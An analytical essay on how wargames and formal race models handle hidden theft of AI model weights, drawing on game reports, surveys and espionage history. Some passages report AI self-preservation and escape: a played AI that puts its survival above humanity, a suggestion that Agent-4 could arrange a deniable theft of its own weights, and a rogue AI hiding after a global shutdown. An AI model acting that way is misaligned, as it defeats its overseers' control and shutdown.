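In every round, a team takes two actions and assigns its researchers to projects. At least one action must be public, so a team that wants to steal in secret must use its only secret action to do it. All teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others are doing. The facilitator then works out the results, handling secret actions in private.

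The teams have scores for military strength, influence, money and cyber power. They use cyber power to hack others and to defend themselves. The facilitator settles actions with six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. If an action needs only one success, a team that throws three dice succeeds about 70% of the time.

Technology advances along a tree with four levels. Research on one level opens up the next and unlocks products and capabilities, such as software that finds security holes by itself. The designers call the technology at the top radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team wins by building this AI safely, or by keeping one of its scores three points above everyone else's for a full round. Everyone loses if a team builds it without enough safety work, or if global stability falls to zero.

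These rules encourage theft. A large enough lead in cyber power wins the game, so teams have a reason to collect cyber power even if they don't plan to steal anything. Once they have it, stealing takes little extra effort. The slides set no penalty for getting caught, such as the loss of spies that China risks in AI 2027.

### Theft in 43 games

In a 2025 article in the journal *Futures*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions, one about recurring storylines and strategies, and then the three sorted their answers into groups together. A fourth author, who wasn't a facilitator, led their discussions. To help them remember the games, the facilitators had forms they had filled in after 17 of them and client reports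 for about a quarter of the games.

The article says little about theft, although it was common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many thefts there were, what share succeeded, or how long the victims took to notice. The game also has only one category for stolen research, so readers can't tell whether a thief got a model it could run immediately or know-how for building the next one. The forms included a question about how prominent espionage and cyber operations were, so better figures may exist for those 17 games.

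According to the facilitators, governments and companies use their cyber power early in a game to steal intellectual property or sabotage research. By the late rounds they have much more cyber power, and a theft can decide the game. Surprisingly often, one side leads in AI while the other leads in cyber power, and the side that is behind in AI steals what it needs. American companies and their government sometimes anticipate this and pool their defences, but the thief can still succeed with a good dice roll.

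Teams often stole in secret, and their victims were "frequently blindsided" in the last rounds, when they realised that all their earlier progress might not matter. By then it was usually too late to do much. A theft discovered just one round later has stayed hidden for two years of game time, whereas in AI 2027 only eight months pass between the theft of Agent-2 and the vote on Agent-4.

Players were surprised even though many of them knew the subject. In 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The introductory slides also tell every player that teams can hack each other. Knowing that theft was possible apparently didn't lead them to plan as if it had already happened. One likely reason is that defence takes up one of a team's two actions.

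The thief can be China or the United States. In one of the article's examples, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals at Western companies to reveal research secrets. In another, the US government and Microsoft attack a secret Tencent project to build transformative AI. Written scenarios rarely consider that an American theft could mislead China about its own position.

#### What players do with a lead

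Once a late theft is discovered, the teams may attack each other or start negotiating. Sometimes they do neither, and both build transformative AI. Each system then needs its own safety roll, and one unsafe system is enough to prevent a good ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one system and 49% with two. In this game a theft can therefore do harm by adding a second system, whether or not anyone notices the theft. Noticing it helps only if the victim then stops the thief or makes a deal with it.

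A hidden theft does extra harm when the leader uses its lead to work on safety, but leaders in Intelligence Rising seldom do this at the end of the game. In almost every game, facilitators offered the team about to deploy transformative AI a chance to wait, and no team delayed because of safety concerns. A team that deploys as soon as it can will do so whether its lead is one round or three.

The facilitators recall that some groups paused before reaching the top level of the technology tree to check that their AI was safe, and that these games often avoided catastrophe. A secret theft during such a pause would be dangerous. When teams agree to slow down or to build transformative AI together, the facilitator asks each team privately whether it will keep its word, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity secretly chooses not to.

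The facilitators consider stolen models or secrets one of the most likely triggers of a war late in the game. They also describe many games in which the side about to lose the race attacked the leader. A successful secret theft might postpone such an attack, since the thief no longer expects to lose and the leader has no reason to retaliate. The danger would come later, when the leader finds out. This is an inference from how the games went, and the article doesn't compare games with and without a theft.

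#### Whose judgment the games record

The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the article. They also exchanged lessons between games, so their impressions aren't independent, as they acknowledge. They may also remember a dramatic theft, such as one where a team learned in the final round that China had its model, more readily than a theft in round two that made no difference.

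The players were unrepresentative. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk, and the other groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 21 were in the UK and none in China. The facilitators noticed that many players found it easier to portray Western leaders than Chinese ones. When the Chinese team decided to steal a model, the decision therefore usually reflected what European or American players guessed Beijing would do.

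Avin and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to take such guesses seriously. In it, people who acted out a conflict with each other predicted the real decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's place. This supports using games to study whether a government would steal a model and how it would react to losing one. It doesn't support a game's detection rate, which doesn't depend on people's decisions in the same way.

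### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises to write AI 2027 and also offers them to outside groups. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, describes an exercise he joined with about a dozen other people. One played the US President, another played the whole AI safety community, and Adler played the AI.

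Each round took half an hour and covered a few months. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated, and AI improved at the pace of the original scenario. Dice determined the AI's initial values. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. His post doesn't mention any theft. Because the pace of progress was fixed in advance, a theft would presumably have changed who had the best model but not when it arrived.

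Another player has written about two of these games with different premises. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, much as in Plan A, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. China was ahead on safety and put all its resources into closing the compute gap, but it had nothing to offer an American government that was winning and didn't fear a takeover.

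The account of the second game doesn't mention a theft either. This is a little surprising, because for part of the game one unreleased AI with nearly half the world's compute was far ahead of the others, and a copy of it might have given China something to bargain with. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. But the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time. The account may also have left out a theft, since it is a list of lessons by someone who wouldn't reveal who played or even his or her own role.

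There doesn't seem to be a published count of thefts in the project's games or a published rule for who hears about a secret move. The clearest statement about theft is a reply to a reader of AI 2027, who suggested that Agent-4 could protect itself by letting a competitor steal its weights in a way that was hard to detect and easy to deny. One of the scenario's authors found the idea plausible but said that none of the reader's suggestions had come up in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Veld later built his story around the same idea. The move's absence from the games is weak evidence that it wouldn't happen, since a single reader thought of it after many rounds of play had failed to produce it.

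A hidden copy decides the game in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player's account of an exercise with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI openly turned against humanity, and the players had every server in the world unplugged. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Nobody had stolen the model, but the players had the same problem as the victim of a hidden theft, because shutting down the copies they knew about wasn't enough. They lost, though they didn't play out what the hidden AI did next. They mostly agreed that it would probably find a way to win, so the ending rests on their opinion of what a superintelligence could do.

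### Exercises for officials

RAND's "Day After" exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. In each, 10 to 16 participants play senior National Security Council officials advising the President during an AI crisis. A facilitator leads them through two turns in two hours, and they don't need to prepare. No team plays the enemy, so model theft occurs only if the script includes it.

#### Acting without knowing who attacked

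*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario that begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States. The attack strikes vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. In the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks.

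The participants spent much of the first turn trying to identify the attacker, because the best response depended on the answer and the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move on Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

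Some participants looked for measures that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of military systems and isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised. They also wanted the government to get much better at tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

In AI 2027, it is immediately obvious that a state took Agent-2. If the culprit were less clear, officials might learn within hours that a copy was missing and still argue for weeks about how to respond. They might want to retaliate if Chinese spies had taken it, but they would want China's help finding it if the model had copied itself out. In Veld's story both explanations are partly true, because Agent-4 helps Chinese hackers take it.

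The participants in Robot Insurgency know from the start that something terrible has happened, whereas a developer that hasn't detected a theft has no reason to convene a response. The exercise shows how people cope with an attack they know about but can't attribute. Measures that make sense whoever the attacker is would still partly apply to a hidden theft, because a developer can improve its security without knowing that it has lost a model. However, better security wouldn't correct the developer's estimate of its lead.

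The four runs of RAND's wargame are only partial evidence about officials, because just 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts, nine of them junior. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

#### Judging how far along China is

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise that is more relevant to the question of leads. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a human, within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

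The participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true and how much time was left. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage over its rivals wanted aggressive action, even if it bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. The participants' advice depended on their estimate of where each country stood. The scenario includes no theft, but a hidden one would make that estimate wrong. One line in the briefing could add a theft, such as a statement that China's 12-month schedule relies on a model it has copied.

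#### No exercise that starts from stolen weights

The other official exercises start from different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions about a fictional government-backed model that criminals use for cyberattacks. In the second turn, anyone can download a competing model with equal abilities and few safeguards, and the government loses the leverage it had over the first model's developer. Publishing stolen weights would have a similar effect.

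In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game about Taiwan with members of two US House committees as players. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says an AI agent of the same name played China. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets, and a side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. Red Kraken attacked ports first and later the data that American logistics software relied on. The targets didn't include the weights of AI models.

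None of these exercises begins with stolen weights, and no published report seems to describe an official exercise that does. But most exercises have no public record. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations, while the published reports on these three American and European scenarios and Robot Insurgency cover a few dozen sessions at most.

The nearest match is a game that Contrary Research built for a retreat. Five teams play through the world of AI 2027 from mid-2026 to mid-2028, in six rounds of about six months each. All players learn from the introduction that, unless they change the course of events, China will steal a model's weights in a two-hour cyberattack in early 2027 and the United States will retaliate. The American teams therefore know about the theft before it happens, even earlier than the Americans in AI 2027 do.

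A later theft in the same game could stay secret. Teams submit their actions privately, an AI decides the results without dice, and each team sees only its own scores. Contrary Research's *CLASSIFIED — TEAM EYES ONLY*, the secret briefing for the Chinese team, lists weight theft as one way to raise the team's "compute parity" score. The score starts at 35, and at 70 China has effectively caught up. If China stole a second model, the Chinese team would see its score rise while the Americans still believed they had their old lead. The score's name is misleading, since a stolen model doesn't add any chips.

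### How the rules decide who finds out

The exercises handle secrecy in very different ways, and they also differ in how much time passes before the players can react.

| Exercise | Time covered by a round | Secret moves | Who announces results | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Two years | One of two actions can be secret | Facilitator, in public or in private | Very common |
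| AI Futures Project | A few months | No published rule | Facilitator | Not in the players' accounts |
| Contrary Research | Six months | All actions are secret until the AI reveals results | AI, in public and in private | Written into the background |
| Robot Insurgency | A week between turns | None, because no team plays the attacker | Briefer, from a script | None |

The player slides for Intelligence Rising describe one roll for a theft, which determines whether it succeeds. Without a second roll for whether the victim detects it, the facilitator has to decide who learns of a successful theft and whether a failed attempt alerts the victim, and two facilitators could reasonably decide differently.

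Facilitators have to decide quickly. In one online game of Intelligence Rising, the player running Alphabet wanted to develop advanced AI in secret, in breach of an international agreement, but didn't understand how secret actions worked and so did it openly. China responded with cyberattacks and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters. The facilitator wrote afterwards that a dice roll should have decided whether Alphabet could keep the project secret, but that the move had come as a surprise. Secrecy in that game depended a good deal on how well players knew the rules, since China's player had played before and had used secret moves from the first round to build up cyber power.

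Facilitators can also reveal a theft accidentally. If Tencent suddenly moves up two levels on a shared board, the Americans will wonder how. To keep the theft secret, the facilitator has to hide Tencent's new research as well, which the rules allow because teams can keep their research assignments private. Moves are easier to hide online than around a table, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising found it harder to keep track of the whole story when many private conversations ran at once.

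The game is mainly meant to teach, and victims who never hear about a theft learn nothing from it about security. Facilitators therefore have a reason to reveal a theft before the game ends, while the players can still feel the consequences. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a typical game lasts four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten it further hadn't worked well. The limited time and the need to teach may be part of why so many victims found out in the last rounds.

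A player who knows the genre, for example from reading AI 2027, may assume that China has the model whatever the facilitator announces, and may plan around a smaller lead. Even if the rules hid the theft, that player's estimate of the lead would be about right. The 43 games in the *Futures* article all took place before AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so today's players may be harder to surprise than the players in those games.

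### The same theft, announced and hidden

A simplified round based on Intelligence Rising, with invented numbers, shows how much the facilitator's choice matters. Alphabet needs three more points of research to build transformative AI and earns three per round. Tencent needs eight and earns two. The game has six rounds and is now in round 3. Alphabet could finish in round 4, while Tencent would need until round 7, after the game has ended.

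China uses its secret action to steal Alphabet's research for Tencent. It throws six dice and needs two successes, which it gets about 65% of the time. If it succeeds, Tencent will need only three more points, so it will finish in round 5.

| Round | If the facilitator tells everyone | If the facilitator tells only China and Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alphabet learns that Tencent can finish in round 5 | Alphabet still thinks Tencent can't finish in time |
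| 4 | Alphabet does one round of safety work, and the US can attack Tencent or offer talks | Alphabet does its first round of safety work |
| 5 | Alphabet and Tencent both finish | Tencent finishes alone, while Alphabet does more safety work |
| 6 | – | Alphabet was going to finish now |

If the theft is known, Alphabet skips its second round of safety work to finish at the same time as Tencent. The Americans also get a chance to interfere. If a cyberattack in round 4 takes two points from Tencent, Tencent won't finish until round 6. If the theft stays hidden, Alphabet follows a plan that would be sensible if it still had its lead, and Tencent deploys first, possibly without any safety work of its own.

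The theft and the dice rolls are the same in both columns, and only the announcement differs. An observer could therefore conclude from this round either that theft makes races more dangerous or that it doesn't.

With a separate roll for detection, the facilitator would not have to decide whether Alphabet notices the theft. If Alphabet rolls one die at the end of each round and notices the theft on a 5 or 6, the chance that it misses the theft in both round 3 and round 4 is about 44%. If it finds out at the end of round 4, it can still switch to building and finish in round 5, as it would have if it had known from the start. It loses only the chance to interfere in round 4. If it finds out a round later, it is too late, because it has already spent round 5 on safety work.

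The outcome also depends on Alphabet using its lead for safety, but the real teams in Intelligence Rising never delayed deployment for that reason. If Alphabet instead built its AI in round 4, it would finish before Tencent in both columns, so the hidden theft would not change who came first.

### Why nobody has made this comparison with real players

Nobody seems to have published a pair of games that differ only in whether the victim knows about a theft. RAND's exercises would suit this comparison because they are short and RAND already repeats the same scenario with new groups. RAND could tell half the groups in the first turn that China has copied the leading American model, then have every group advise the President on whether the company should pause. This would show how much the news changes the advice. In the second turn, RAND could tell the other groups about the theft and see what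 they regret.

Four sessions wouldn't be enough for a comparison, because the groups differ too much. A group of former deputy secretaries and a group of junior analysts might disagree about a pause regardless of what they knew about the theft. Organisers also tend to choose players for their own purposes. For *AGI × Animals Wargame*, held in Warsaw in September 2025, they picked 19 leaders of the animal movement for their potential influence on its direction. That suits a workshop, but a comparison would need many similar groups, randomly assigned to hear about the theft or not.

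In a game with opposing teams, the thief's behaviour also varies from one session to the next. An AI opponent like Red Kraken could reduce this problem by using similar tactics every time, and it wouldn't need to speak privately to the facilitator. But CSIS trained Red Kraken on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Operations are documented only after someone discovers them, so Red Kraken may be a better model of spies who get caught than of those who don't. Researchers who use formal models of races avoid these problems by leaving out human players, and they can change what one side knows while keeping everything else the same.

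## What formal models of races say about a theft the victim does not know of

In the best-known formal models of a technology race, a leader takes more care when it knows it is far ahead. A developer that hasn't noticed a theft still thinks it is far ahead, so it may race less than one that has noticed. That could make a disaster less likely, but it could also let the thief win. The models support this only indirectly, because they assume both sides know the same amount about each other, which isn't true after a hidden theft.

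### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

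Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake a leader with safety level s and lead Δ, the second team must set its own safety below s − Δ, so its chance of success is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. The two options are equally good when s = Δ / e, and if the leader's safety were any higher, the second team would lower its own safety and overtake. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader can therefore set its safety no higher than 0.6 with a lead of 0.6, and no higher than 0.2 with a lead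 of 0.2, if it is to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also model teams that know less. With n teams, a team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), so more capable teams are more careful. If teams don't know their own capability either, they all choose a safety level of μ / (en). Both safety levels are again capped at 1.

Knowledge of capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 3, the formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if nobody knows any capability, 15% if each team knows only its own, and 30% if everybody knows everything. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they are close in capability. But if enmity is low and cutting corners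 gains a lot of speed, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They consider two states and call each state's capability minus its safety level its performance, k. State 1's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

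Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a performance advantage is. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the formula for the leader's safety becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once m passes 6 (a higher m means luck matters less). Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in a new field and high in the final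 stages of a race. If they are right, knowing a rival's capability is most dangerous late in the race, when a stolen model is also worth most.

But these comparisons are averages over every possible gap between the two states, whereas a theft narrows the gap unless the thief overtakes the victim. So the more relevant result is how a leader responds when it sees its lead shrink. In *Racing to the Precipice*, it becomes less careful unless the smaller lead is still big enough for complete safety.

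Two Cold War cases in the same article show that a country may slow down when it underestimates its rival and speed up when it overestimates it. Before Sputnik, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he sped up the American programme, which launched its first satellite four months later. With long-range missiles, the Americans thought they were far behind and built quickly. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4. A hidden theft leads the victim to underestimate its rival, as the United States did before Sputnik.

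### A hidden theft in the simpler model

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model theft, but its formula for public knowledge is easy to extend to it. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and a theft cuts the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.2. If the leader does not know of the theft, it keeps the safety level that suited its old lead. The thief knows this and cuts its own safety just enough to win.

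| | No theft | Detected theft | Hidden theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leader's safety level | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Winner | Leader | Leader | Thief |
| Winner's safety level | 0.6 | 0.2 | Just under 0.4 |
| Chance of disaster | 40% | 80% | Just over 60% |

The hidden theft is less likely to end in disaster than the detected one, because the victim doesn't panic and the thief doesn't have to cut safety as far to win. But the victim's chance of success falls from 60% to zero, compared with 20% if it detects the theft.

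The safety advantage of a hidden theft also disappears if the theft is smaller. If the lead falls only from 0.6 to 0.4, a victim that knows chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the victim doesn't know, the thief has to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win, and the chance of disaster is slightly more than 80%. At maximum enmity, a hidden theft is safer than a detected one only if it removes more than half the lead.

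In this extension, an unaware victim still races less, but the race as a whole may not be safer, because that also depends on the thief. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives another reason to worry about the thief. It finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind isn't very capable, the one behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, which a theft could let it do.

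There is some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. Each round, players could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice also paid more, but it raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose it more often.

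That result is weak, though. It came from an exploratory analysis done after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. Whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice was a stronger predictor. The experiment also didn't give anyone a false belief about their position. If the pattern holds for developers, a victim that notices neither the theft nor the thief's corner-cutting has two fewer reasons to cut corners itself.

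### What the thief knows and the victim doesn't

Neither of the two main formal models covers a hidden theft. Each considers three cases, in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. After a hidden theft, the thief probably knows both its own capability and the victim's, because it has the victim's AI model, while the victim's estimate of the thief's capability is out of date. Both formal models also draw each competitor's capability independently, whereas copying an AI model ties the thief's capability to the victim's. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to future research a formal model in which states can choose to spy.

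*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a more recent RAND paper, assumes that both countries have the same information, so its model doesn't cover a theft the victim does not know of. The paper lists private information as a possible extension.

In two models from 2026, one or both sides lack some information, but the hidden event is not a theft. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a firm that learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped developing AI. If the delay is too long, stopping first is pointless, and both firms can end up racing until disaster strikes. Ignorance makes this race worse because the firm doesn't know that its rival has become less threatening, whereas the victim of a hidden theft doesn't know that its rival has become more threatening.

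The other model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), comes closer to describing a false lead. Each of two firms can race at full speed or limit itself to the slower speed g at which safety research advances. Each sees the other's models only when they are deployed, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during this lag gains a lead of L × (1 − g). If g is half of full speed and models stay internal for six months, the cheater gets three months of full-speed work ahead while its rival still thinks they are level.

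Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot both keep to the safe pace, however short the lag. At intermediate risk they can if the lag is below a certain limit, and at high risk they can whatever the lag. Hidden progress therefore makes restraint harder to sustain. The firms in this model know about the lag and can take it into account, so the result need not contradict the idea that an unaware victim races less. A developer that worries about hidden thefts may refuse to pause, while one that has never considered them is willing to pause because it wrongly believes it is ahead.

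The model would need changes to include a theft, because a thief gains months of progress almost at once, while a firm's capability in the model can never grow faster than full speed. The lag is also the same for both firms, so neither starts with better information than the other.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a more one-sided case, in which one laboratory knows how advanced it is and its rival has to guess. The laboratory may publish a warning about a dangerous capability, which helps others defend against it but also suggests that the laboratory has made progress. The rival keeps to its planned pace unless it sees a warning, which may lead it to speed up. Advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they have more to lose.

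Treating the thief as the informed laboratory in Ding's model suggests that the thief should stay quiet, and that its silence will keep the victim at its planned pace. The match isn't exact, because the rival in the model doesn't know how advanced the other laboratory is but does know the odds, which a victim that had never considered theft wouldn't know.

Knowing the odds of a theft might not change the leader's choice of safety level much. Suppose the leader in the earlier table thinks there is a 25% chance that a theft has reduced its lead to 0.2, and it has to set its safety level before its rival does. If it chooses 0.6, it loses whenever there has been a theft, so its chance of success is 75% × 60%, or 45%. If it chooses 0.2, it always wins the race but succeeds only 20% of the time. Choosing 0.6 is therefore better unless the leader thinks a theft is more than two-thirds likely.

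A theft is harder to keep secret if the thief also wants to use what it stole. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) describes a game in which one player profits from inside information, but each use makes the other player more suspicious, and enough suspicion ends the game. Of these models, this is probably the closest to the situation of a thief that releases a stolen AI model. But the suspicious player follows a fixed rule and doesn't think about what the informed player is trying to hide. The game also has no trade-off between safety and speed.

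The pieces of a model of hidden theft exist, but none of these models combines them. A complete model would need a thief that can jump ahead and a victim that assigns some probability to this, and it would need to let both choose their level of safety.

### A pause on a false lead

A simple calculation shows how the false belief can harm a leader that slows down. Suppose a developer thinks it is 6 months ahead, but a hidden theft has cut its lead to 2 months. It pauses for 3 months to work on safety, while the rival progresses at a fraction r of the leader's normal speed.

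During the pause, the rival gains 3r months. The gap afterwards is 6 − 3r months if there was no theft and 2 − 3r if there was. If the chance of a hidden theft is q, the expected gap is

(1 − q)(6 − 3r) + q(2 − 3r) = 6 − 3r − 4q

The table uses q = 25%, which is an invented number. The half-speed case is roughly DeepCent's pace in August 2027 in *AI 2027*.

| Rival's speed, r | Gap without theft | Gap with hidden theft | Expected gap | Chance of being behind |
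|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months | 0% |
| 0.75 | 3.75 months | −0.25 months | 2.75 months | 25% |
| 1 | 3 months | −1 month | 2 months | 25% |

At full speed, the expected gap is 2 months, but the leader ends up either 3 months ahead or 1 month behind. The expected gap wouldn't fall to zero until the chance of theft reached 75%, and the leader would be running a large risk of losing the race long before that. Whenever r is above two-thirds, the leader's chance of having fallen behind is q.

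The average lead is more misleading when luck matters less. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula can turn each possible lead into a chance of winning, if months of lead stand in for performance. In the full-speed case with m = 0.25, where luck matters a lot, a leader that is 2 months ahead wins 62% of the time, and the true chance, taking both possible leads into account, is also about 62%. With m = 2, where luck matters much less, a leader that is 2 months ahead wins 98% of the time, but the true chance is only 78%. A planner who looked only at the average would then think the pause carried almost no risk, when it carries about a 22% chance of losing.

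The calculation also holds fixed several things that a theft would change. The most important is r, because a stolen model speeds up the thief's research. Suppose r is 0.5 without the theft and 0.8 with it. The gap without theft is still 4.5 months, but the gap with theft is −0.4 months instead of 0.5. At q = 25%, the expected gap falls only from 3.5 months to about 3.3, but the chance of being behind rises from zero to 25%. A leader that estimated r from the rival's past speed would miss this risk.

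The other numbers held fixed matter less, but they could also vary. A large lead gives rivals more reason to steal, so q may be highest when a pause looks safest. A theft during the pause could take the leader's newest model and cut the gap to almost nothing. A leader that learned of the theft partway through the pause could end the pause early. At r = 1, it would still be a month ahead if it found out after one month, but would have no lead if it found out after two.

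If the rival also stopped, r would be zero, and the leader would still be 2 months ahead after the pause even though it never learned of the theft. A leader that can't tell whether its model has been stolen could therefore protect itself by making sure its rival has paused too, though that might be just as hard to check.

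## How the assumption of detection compares with surveys and real cases

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain detects the theft of Agent-2 the same morning. Real victims of state espionage have often taken months, and sometimes years, to notice it. While the scenario's security supplement was being prepared, ten security workshop participants estimated a slightly less than 50% chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month.

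### What security professionals expect

Dean used two polls from workshops at FAR.Labs, an office space for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. At the first, in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants said whether they agreed with three statements. At the second, held online in January 2025, a group of ten gave numerical estimates. The table shortens the wording.

| Statement | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
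| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030 | 78% agree, 15% neutral, 7% disagree | 2024 |
| No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 63% agree, 19% neutral, 19% disagree | 2024 |
| If AI security became the top US defence priority, with over $100 billion, a developer could reach SL5 in under six months | 22% agree, 22% neutral, 56% disagree | 2024 |
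| If a state steals frontier weights from the US in 2027, the US government will find out in under a month | 46.9% likely | 2025 |
| If the US government learns that China stole a model with strong hacking skills, it will urgently raise security to SL5 within six months | 32.8% likely | 2025 |
| A US government project with 200 top AI researchers, selected to avoid this, will include a foreign spy or a coerced person | 51% likely (31.7% for a Chinese project) | 2025 |

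The 78% is the share of people who thought a theft likely, not the probability of one. Someone who puts the chance at 55% and someone who puts it at 99% would both agree with the statement. The statement also doesn't cover whether anyone would notice the theft.

Only the fourth statement is about detection. Dean raised the answer slightly because he expected the government to watch AI companies more closely in a year of fast progress. His adjusted answer was discovery within a month. In the story, the alarm comes the same morning, which is even more optimistic. The fourth statement covers only detection by the government, so a theft that a company noticed but kept quiet about would count as a failure.

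If early discovery doesn't change the odds of a strong response, the fourth and fifth answers together give about a 15% chance that the government learns of the theft within a month and then reaches SL5 within six months. Dean allows OpenBrain about a year.

Ten people is a very small sample. If the figures are averages, as the decimals suggest, one person changing their answer from 20% to 80% would raise the average by six points. People who attend AI security workshops may also worry about theft more than other security professionals do. Both polls are about two years old, and no newer published survey seems to cover how soon anyone would detect a theft of weights.

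### How long state operations went unnoticed

The physicist Klaus Fuchs began passing British atomic research to the Soviet Union in 1941, and later gave it the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos. Western governments learned from a Soviet defector in 1945 that Moscow was spying on the bomb project, but they didn't know about Fuchs until 1949, when American codebreakers identified him from decrypted Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950.

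When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first test. Undetected spying was only one reason for the error, but US officials had been planning as if their lead were years longer than it was. The case is probably the closest real parallel to an AI developer that pauses because it overestimates its lead.

Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds, an American software company, by September 2019. From March 2020, SolarWinds' customers, including several US government departments, installed updates in which the hackers had hidden a back door. The security company FireEye found the back door in December 2020, 15 months after the first known entry, while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. SolarWinds learned of it from FireEye.

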